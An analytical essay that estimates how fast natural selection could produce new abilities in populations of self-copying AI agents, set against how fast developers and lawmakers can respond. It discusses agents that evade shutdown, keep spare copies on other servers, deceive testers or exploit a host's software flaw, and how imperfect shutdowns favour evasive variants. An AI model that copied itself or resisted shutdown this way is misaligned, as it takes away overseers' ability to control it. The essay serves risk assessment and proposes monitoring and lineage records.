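One of Lenski's flasks produces nearly 500 million new cells a day. A million agents copying themselves every 50 minutes would produce 29 million copies a day, so they would need about 17 days to produce as many copies as the flask produces cells in one day.

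The gap matters most for rare mutations. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and a million agents would need about 800 years to make that many copies. Another 9 trillion cells, grown from 60 bacteria from the first 15,000 generations, contained no citrate users either. Later bacteria were more likely to mutate to use citrate, but only about 6.6 in ten trillion of their cells did. At that rate, a million agents would take about 140 years to produce one such mutant.

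The two conversions can disagree in either direction:

| Adaptation | Generations | Time at 50 minutes each | Copies made | Time for a million agents to make as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, 26% fitter | 2,000 | 69 days | 150 billion | 14 years |
| *E. coli*, citrate use | 31,500 | 3 years | 2.4 trillion | 220 years |
| Phage lambda, second way in | 580 | 20 days | 3.6 trillion | 340 years |
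| Avida, EQU (the lineage traced in detail) | 4,400 | 5 months | 16 million | 13 hours |

The virus needed few generations but trillions of copies. The Avida programs needed very few copies, because they mutated far more often than bacteria and could build on easier functions.

Counting mutations instead of copies gives another answer. The 8.4 trillion cells would have carried about 3.4 billion new single-letter mutations. If every copy of an agent contained one new change, a million agents would produce that many changes in four months. But changing a line in a prompt is not equivalent to changing a letter of DNA, and most changes of either kind do nothing useful.

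The ancestor and its environment can matter more than any of these counts. Minnich and Hovde's bacteria evolved citrate use in 12 to 100 generations, which would take agents between 10 hours and three and a half days, not three years. An estimate for agents therefore has to start from the chance that a copy gains the ability and the advantage it brings, rather than from microbial times.

### The assumed inputs

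Suppose the effective population size is 1,000, although the actual number of agents could be much larger, and the new ability gives its carriers a 10 per cent advantage (s = 0.1). Nobody has measured either number in a population of copying agents.

U_b normally covers every helpful mutation, but here it covers only those that provide the new ability, as if no other useful change were possible. The calculation also assumes a value for U_b of either 0.00001, to represent random errors that occasionally do something useful, or 0.01, to represent edits by a language model. The second value is several times lower than the one in 20 suggested by the coding systems, because those systems could use any improvement, not just one particular ability.

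In Hintze's small models, this rate depended heavily on what the errors could change. In the population whose settings came from 48 lines of arithmetic, the two mutations that took over both arose among the first 300 or so offspring, which suggests a rate of nearly one in 100. In the lineage that carried 100 facts, Hintze tested 601 offspring and found no beneficial mutation.

This section considers three generation times: 50 minutes, two days and six months. The 50 minutes comes from Palisade's tests. Two days is roughly how long Hintze needed to teach one offspring on a data-centre processor, and it would also suit agents that spend most of their time on other work. Six months is the longest gap between releases of the models Palisade tested.

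### When one mutation is enough

At the lower rate, the earlier formulas give an average wait of 1,000 generations for a mutant whose lineage survives, and another 46 generations for that lineage to reach half of the population. At 50 minutes a generation, the wait is 35 days and the spread takes another 1.6 days.

Desai and Fisher's conditions for these formulas hold here. The advantage of 0.1 is well above 1/N (0.001) and fairly small compared with 1. The population produces 0.01 beneficial mutants per generation, far below the rate of about 0.2 at which sweeps begin to overlap. If new mutants survived as often as they do among dividing cells, the wait would be only 12 days.

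The wait of 35 days is also only an average. About 18 per cent of populations would produce a successful mutant in the first week, and 5 per cent would still not have one after 104 days.

At the higher rate, ten new mutants appear in every generation and about one of them founds a lasting lineage, so there is almost no wait. The time depends on how fast the ability spreads. The figure of 46 generations is too high here, because it follows a single lineage while new carriers keep appearing. Ochs and Desai give a formula that includes them. The time for carriers to reach a share f of the population is

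ln[(1 + (s/U_b)f)/(1 − f)]/(s + U_b) generations.

Half of the agents would have the ability after 23 generations (19 hours), and 99 per cent would have it after 64 generations (just over two days).

### When the first of two mutations is useless

Now suppose the ability requires two changes, and the first has no effect by itself. Each change is as likely per copy as the single mutation was before.

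At the lower rate, Weissman and colleagues' formula for large populations gives a wait of 100,000 generations, or 9.5 years. With these inputs, the boundary between small and large populations is exactly 1,000, which is also the number of agents. The formula for smaller populations gives the same wait.

At the border, the second change can appear either before or after the first has spread to every agent, so the wait is shorter than either formula suggests. *A waiting time problem arising from the study of multi-stage carcinogenesis* (Durrett, Schmidt and Schweinsberg, 2007) solves this case for cells that collect mutations on the way to cancer. Its result divides the wait by 1.433, which leaves about 70,000 generations, or 6.6 years. The result fit reasonably well with 10,000 simulations of 1,000 cells in which the second mutation had a one-in-a-million chance. The agents have the same chance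 of completing the second step, since one copy in 100,000 gains the mutation and one such mutant in ten founds a lasting lineage.

Further changes of this kind would add to the time without multiplying it. With only 1,000 agents, an adaptation that needed three changes, none useful until all three were present, would take about 100,000 generations longer than one that needed two, because the first change would usually have to spread to the whole population by chance. The total would be about 16 years.

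At the higher rate, Weissman and colleagues' formula for populations with many first mutants gives a wait of 12 generations, or 10 hours, before the ability starts to spread. With these inputs, the formula is reliable only up to about 640 agents. Above that number, several lineages with both changes become established at about the same time, so it is better to calculate the expected numbers of agents with neither, one or both changes. By that calculation, half of the population has the ability after about 50 generations, or 1.7 days.

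A useless first step therefore makes the adaptation almost 70 times slower at the lower rate but only about twice as slow at the higher one. The next table gives the time until half of the agents have the ability:

| Changes needed | Chance of each per copy | Generations | 50 minutes each | 2 days each | 6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100,000 | 1,050 | 36 days | 6 years | 520 years |
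| One | 1 in 100 | 23 | 19 hours | 6 weeks | 11 years |
| Two | 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 | 6.6 years | 380 years | 35,000 years |
| Two | 1 in 100 | 50 | 1.7 days | 14 weeks | 25 years |

The last two columns need caution. If models reproduced by teaching their offspring, a generation of 1,000 would cost $100,000 to $200,000 at the rental prices for Hintze's processor. The six-month column shows only that unaided selection would be extremely slow if each copy took six months. It does not describe an AI company's releases, because a company can move every customer to a better model at once.

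### Which input matters most?

The two cases with the lower mutation rate are a useful starting point, because every input affects them. The following table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten:

| Change | One mutation | Two mutations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 days | 6.6 years |
| Mutation rate ten times higher | 5 days | 3 months |
| Mutation rate ten times lower | 11 months | 90 years |
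| 10,000 agents | 6 days | 11 months |
| 100 agents | 11 months | 10 years |
| Advantage of 100 per cent | 7 days | 4 years |
| Advantage of 1 per cent | 12 months | 10 years |
| Generation of 5 minutes | 4 days | 8 months |
| Generation of 8 hours 20 minutes | 12 months | 66 years |

The rows for a 100 per cent advantage are rough, because the formulas assume a much smaller advantage. These rows use Desai and Fisher's more exact result that half of the mutants with this advantage survive.

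If one mutation is enough, all four inputs matter about equally, because almost all of the time is spent waiting and the wait is proportional to each input or to its inverse. If the ability needs two mutations, the mutation rate matters most because it affects both steps. Raising the rate tenfold shortens the time more than twentyfold.

The mutation rate is also the most uncertain input. The two values in the calculation differ by a factor of a thousand, and the true rate for a particular ability could be far below both. Raising the rate a thousandfold cuts the time for an adaptation that needs one mutation from 36 days to 19 hours. Raising the number of agents a thousandfold cuts it only to about three days, because the first carriers then have to spread through a population of a million. For an adaptation that needs two mutations, the higher rate cuts the time from 6.6 years to 1.7 days,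 and the larger population cuts it to 18 days.

Once useful edits are common, however, generation time matters most. At a rate of 0.01, carriers already appear in every generation, so ten times as many agents would save no time. If agents took a day to copy themselves instead of 50 minutes, the adaptation would take 23 days instead of 19 hours.

How much the first change helps or harms an agent by itself affects the time at least as much as any input in the table. If each of the two changes gave a 10 per cent advantage, the adaptation would take two ordinary sweeps, or 73 days at the lower rate. If the first change were useless by itself, it would take 6.6 years, and if the first change made agents 1 per cent worse at copying, 95 years. The experiments with phage lambda and citrate also differed in how much the early changes helped by themselves.

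### What the calculation leaves out

The environment stays the same throughout the calculation, but the advantage of a new ability may not last. Suppose the ability exploits a flaw in a hosting company's software, and the company fixes the flaw after two weeks. With one mutation at the lower rate, the ability would have reached half of the agents by then in only about 30 per cent of populations. Changes in the environment can also help adaptation, as they did when resistant bacteria made the virus's intermediate mutations more valuable.

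The calculation also assumes that no other useful mutation is available. Suppose ordinary improvements, each also worth 10 per cent, arise in one copy in 100, and the new ability in one copy in 100,000. Desai and Fisher's formula for competing mutations implies that about one beneficial mutation in 77 would then spread to the whole population, instead of one in ten. The average wait for the new ability would rise from 35 days to about nine months. This figure is rough because the fittest agents would be about 40 per cent fitter than average, and the formula assumes a much smaller lead.

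Simple improvements can also permanently block a more complex ability. Suppose the agents could acquire a single change that gives a 5 per cent advantage but is incompatible with the two-step ability, and that all three changes have the lower rate. By the reasoning of Ochs and Desai's model, the single change would take over in about 97 of every 100 populations, making the 6.6 years irrelevant to most of them. Leon and colleagues' explanation for the delay in citrate use involves a milder form of this competition.

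Shutdowns also lengthen these times. If occasional shutdowns reduce the effective population size from 1,000 to 100, the wait for one mutation rises from about a month to nearly a year. Adaptations that require two changes are more vulnerable to shutdowns. At the lower rate, a lineage with the first change typically has to survive for hundreds of generations before the second appears, which takes weeks even at 50 minutes a generation. If the operator replaced every agent with the original version once a week, few such lineages would last long enough.

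The number of agents could grow, however. A population that started with one agent and doubled every 50 minutes would make 8.4 trillion copies in 36 hours instead of 800 years. It would run out of machines long before that, since after 21 doublings it would exceed the 1.7 million copies that OpenAI's computers could have held at the end of 2025. But even a short period of growth could speed up adaptation. *Sequential mutations in exponentially growing populations* reports that in growing tumours, the wait for the next mutation gets shorter as each new one speeds up growth.

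Finally, the calculation assumes that some mutation can produce the ability. If agents can change only their prompts and tools, some abilities may be impossible for their model with any prompt or tools. For those abilities, the chance per copy is zero, so more agents or faster copying would not help. Agents would have to wait until somebody changed the weights or gave them a better model, and the formulas cannot predict when that would happen.

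## Could selection outpace human decisions about AI?

The calculated times for selection to produce a new ability range from 19 hours to thousands of years. Whether the shortest times matter depends on how quickly people can notice a change among copying agents, agree on a response and carry it out.

### How quickly can people respond?

A company can act fastest on agents that run on its own computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job that generates model output on the company's research machines. Once somebody decides to stop a job, the output ends within 35 seconds. It also ends if the system fails. Noticing a problem takes longer. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training*, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the monitoring will need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it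 covers.

Deciding what to change can take weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted part of its training for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR published its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face about a month after it happened.

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

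New laws take longer still. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect 94 days later. He had vetoed a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Counting from that first bill, California took more than a year to bring a law into force.

The table converts these times into generations of copying agents:

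| Human action | Time | Generations of 50 minutes | Generations of 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a job at OpenAI | 35 seconds | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| Raising an alert (OpenAI's target) | 30 minutes | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Reporting in California, imminent threat | 24 hours | 29 | 0.5 |
| Reporting in New York | 72 hours | 86 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's pause | 2 weeks | 400 | 7 |
| Reporting in California, other incidents | 15 days | 430 | 7.5 |
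| Investigating the July incident | about a month | 860 | 15 |
| SB 53, from signature to effect | 94 days | 2,700 | 47 |
| Replacing a model with its successor | 3–6 months | 2,600–5,300 | 46–91 |

Suppose one agent in a thousand carries a variant with a 10 per cent advantage. With 50-minute generations, 1.5 per cent of agents would have the variant after 24 hours, 78 per cent after 72 hours, and almost all after 15 days. With two-day generations, only 0.2 per cent would have it after 15 days.

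Agents can sustain 50-minute generations for days only if they also shut down or displace one another that quickly. If the machines are full and agents run for 30 days on average, only about 12 generations pass during a year of lawmaking.

OpenAI's 35-second figure also applies only to its own research machines. Nobody has such a switch for an agent that carries its own weights and runs on a stranger's server. The legal deadlines start only once a developer knows of an incident. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the incidents California covers include model behaviour that causes or materially risks death or serious injury, among other harms, so a changed prompt that spreads without hurting anyone might never lead to a report. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and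 need further legislation. The agents that have carried their own weights to other machines in tests run on such models.

### Developers may get there first

So far, agents have become better at copying themselves because companies released better models, not because of selection among copies. Air and colleagues cite evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute in which measured self-replication ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. In their own tests, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent between two versions of Claude Opus released nine months apart.

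Selection would need about 27 successive improvements of 10 per cent each to match the rise from 6 to 81 per cent, which is about 13.5-fold. The thousand agents in the earlier example gain one such improvement about every 50 generations, so they would need about 1,350 generations. That would take 47 days at 50 minutes a generation, but more than seven years at two days a generation. Selection could therefore take less than the nine months in principle, but only if 27 such improvements were available without new weights. That seems unlikely, since Lenski's bacteria took 60,000 generations to become 1.7 times as fit as their ancestor.

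Selection could also spread new abilities that developers create. A copying agent could download a newer open-weight model the day it is released and install it in its copies. If the upgraded copies replicated more successfully, they would displace the older agents.

However, developers do not want every trait that helps an agent multiply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it, then wrote new tests and worked on its alignment. An AI company would normally remove a tendency to ignore shutdown commands in the same way, so developers are less likely to introduce such a trait before selection does. Criminals could still do so by writing an instruction to ignore shutdown commands, just as people wrote new computer viruses faster than old ones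 evolved.

AI agents' willingness to copy themselves may change sooner than their ability to do so. The AI Security Institute saw this ability rise but saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. If some agents refuse to copy themselves and others agree, the whole next generation descends from those that agree, so selection for willingness could happen in one generation.

### Inherited learning and borrowed code

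In April 2026, Müller and colleagues argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve. They think such systems could adapt much faster than living things. They give two reasons in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. AI systems can pass on what they have learned, and they can improve themselves by design instead of waiting for random mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

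A third reason is that AI agents could borrow useful functions. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks explains in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that a language model could predict which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for it and add it. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* adds two routes from the paper: adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and merges of whole models.

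The experiments with model-written edits, such as the simulated market, support the first part of this argument. But with these edits, a new ability that needs one edit takes 19 hours, and most of that time is spent on its spread, so better edits can save little more time.

Borrowing can also make a useful tool spread faster. If every agent with the tool passed it to one other agent a day, a thousand agents would have it in ten days, even if each agent copied itself only once a month. The number of generations would then no longer limit how fast the tool spreads. But agents can borrow only what has already been written, so borrowing would quickly give them abilities for which public code exists and help much less with an ability that is new to everyone.

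Boudry and Friederich draw a different conclusion from the same facts. They argue that when improvements pass freely between lineages and arrive in large, planned leaps, natural selection "loses traction" and the process becomes less Darwinian. This is compatible with the claim about speed, because borrowing may make agents change faster even if it makes selection a worse explanation of how they change. Cooper's bacteria, for example, adapted faster when they exchanged DNA, although the exchange made their family tree more tangled.

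### Does human control make evolution slower?

Boudry and Friederich mainly argue that AI resembles a domesticated species. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats meet that test only partly, since most choose their own mates. AI companies decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because people can breed for aggression, as they have with some dogs. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfishness or a drive for dominance while people select against those traits.

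This argument is more about the direction of evolution than its speed. Selective breeding can be much faster than natural selection, so breeders' control slows evolution mainly when they choose to stop. Breeders also control only part of the process if programs design their own successors, as in Harris's model.

Müller and colleagues object that nobody has central control when anyone can download a model or an agent template, change it and pass it on. They consider this more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry answers that people can still be breeders without central control. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a common plan, and their differing preferences made the crops diverge. For the same reason, AI systems might be less likely to converge on one selfish type. This would slow evolution towards better copying, but only while the breeders' preferences differ.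 If most users duplicated whichever agent spread most easily, selection would favour better copying even though people made every choice.

Both sides accept that control can also backfire. Any imperfect attempt to stop agents from reproducing favours those that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a shutdown stops 99 per cent of ordinary agents but only half of those with an evasive habit. If 1 per cent of agents had the habit beforehand, about a third of the survivors will have it. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage would need 41 generations to spread that far, which would take a day or more, while a shutdown can have the same effect in a minute. However, the shutdown also removes most of the population, which slows the arrival of new mutations.

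### The exchange of July 2026

The two sides agree on a good deal. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry shares the biologists' view that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence. But Boudry's PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, disputes how close the danger is. It condenses an essay in which Boudry argues that a drive for self-preservation or dominance does not come with intelligence, and would have to come from a programmer or from "thousands of generations of blind selection". Chess computers, for example, became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

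Boudry also rejects the suggestion by Müller and colleagues that AI may be approaching a "Wuhan moment", because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years. If some agents did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between malware and its defenders, which has lasted decades without a true catastrophe.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable protection when serious or irreversible damage is possible. They write that even AI bred by people can go wrong, because people can test only how a complex system behaves, and such tests can miss rare failures. They also argue that deception, whether it evolves or comes from training, could help AI systems gain the ability to replicate with inherited differences. Their comparison with Wuhan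 was meant to show that people knew the routes by which new diseases emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They recommend "restrained confidence" about when all this might happen and name no period.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that precaution can also do harm, as when a COVID vaccine was suspended over blood clots that the disease itself caused far more often. He adds that breeders always selected for visible traits without understanding the genetics, and that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its success does not affect how often it is copied. This last point is correct for an assistant that only its company can copy, but would be wrong if customers copied the agents that persuaded them best. Boudry nevertheless supports the biologists' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

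Neither side gives a rate of evolution. Boudry puts the selection needed for autonomous drives at "millions of rounds", a thousand times the figure in the earlier essay. At 50 minutes per generation, a thousand generations take 35 days and a million take 95 years. Neither essay derives its number, so the figures cannot show that people would have enough time. Agents may also need far fewer generations to behave as if they wanted to survive. A single added instruction, such as to keep a spare copy on another server, could be enough, even if the agent had no lasting drive of the kind Boudry describes.

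The biologists' point about testing is relevant to speed. Suppose one agent in 10,000 has an inherited tendency to copy itself more often. A tester who examines 100 agents has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. Because the variant would already exist, carriers with a 10 per cent advantage could grow to half of the population in 97 generations, or 3.4 days at 50 minutes per generation. Similarly, in the biologists' example of a trait that comes from training, the trait would need time to spread but not to evolve.

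The history of malware is weak evidence about selection. People wrote most new viruses and most of the defences, so the history mainly shows how human attackers and defenders keep up with each other. Defenders would have less time to respond if the attackers' software improved overnight.

### Is evolution too slow a way to search?

Engineers have better ways to improve a program than evolution, which took nearly four billion years to produce humans. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and adjusts billions of weights at once. Selection uses far less information, since choosing one parent from a thousand agents provides at most about ten bits (log₂ 1,000), as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

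Anyone who wants to improve a model on a measurable task should therefore usually train it. But if agents meet Lewontin's conditions, selection occurs whether or not anyone chooses it as a method or a better algorithm exists. Phage lambda evolved a second way into bacteria in under three weeks, so four billion years isn't a sensible estimate for one adaptation. Selection can also act on changes produced by much better search methods, including edits by a language model or the results of gradient descent.

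The objection is strongest for abilities that companies want. Companies have more processors, better methods and a direct measure of success, so they will usually produce these abilities before selection does.

### When would selection matter?

All the times below assume a self-sustaining population of copying agents, which nobody has yet observed.

Selection could matter within days if generations lasted about an hour and either a helpful variant already existed or a language model wrote one into about one copy in 100. The agents would also need high turnover and enough machines that no single provider could stop them. Monitoring and shut-off arrangements would have to be in place beforehand, because most of the agent population could change before a developer had to file a report.

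Two kinds of population could gain a new ability within months. If agents copied themselves every two days and made skilled edits, half of a population of 1,000 would have the ability after 6 to 14 weeks. If they relied on rare errors but copied themselves every 50 minutes, an ability that needed one change would take about 36 days. People would have time to investigate and perhaps to replace a model, but a law first proposed when the change became visible would probably come too late.

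If copying errors are rare and an adaptation requires two changes, it would take 6.6 years to appear, even at 50 minutes a generation. In that time, a company releasing a model every four months would release about 20. Selection would then matter mainly for an ability that no developer or criminal had already supplied, and only if nobody had shut the population down.

### How would anyone know?

An observer would need to know which agent descended from which. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, model merges and settings. They also propose assessing whether a system can create new instances, keep changes from one instance to the next, produce variation, undergo selection, and reach outside resources such browsers or cloud servers, and forbidding agents to rent cloud servers or deploy themselves without supervision.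 California must begin issuing official incident reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but these will be annual and anonymised, so they will not replace lineage records.

Researchers could first use lineage records to look for inherited differences. If these exist, copies should resemble their parents more than they resemble other agents, in ways that affect how many working copies they make. To rule out inherited accounts or faster servers as the cause of the resemblance, researchers could run parents and copies on identical machines with equal budgets.

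The next sign to look for is *one lineage displacing others*. If a variant grows from 1 to 10 per cent of agents in a week, its ratio to the rest has risen 11-fold. The selection coefficient, s, would be about 0.34 with one generation a day, but only 0.012 with 50-minute generations. Chance can also produce large changes. With an effective population size of 100, a variant carried by 10 per cent of agents typically gains or loses about three percentage points per generation at random. To test whether selection caused the change, researchers could restart an archived ancestor and let it compete with its descendants, as Lenski's group does with frozen bacteria. If every lineage improves on the day a provider updates its model, the update is the likely cause.

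The most convincing evidence of selection would be the same change appearing independently in several lineages, each of which then leaves more copies, because luck is unlikely to explain that. With language models, however, the same edit may recur because the same model wrote it. In the simulated market, Claude tended to write longer prompts even without selection. Researchers would therefore need a comparison group in which the same model rewrites the same agents but a random draw decides which ones leave copies. They would also have to exclude edits that the lineages borrowed from one another. Selection would be the better explanation if the change was clearly more common in the competing lineages than in the comparison group.
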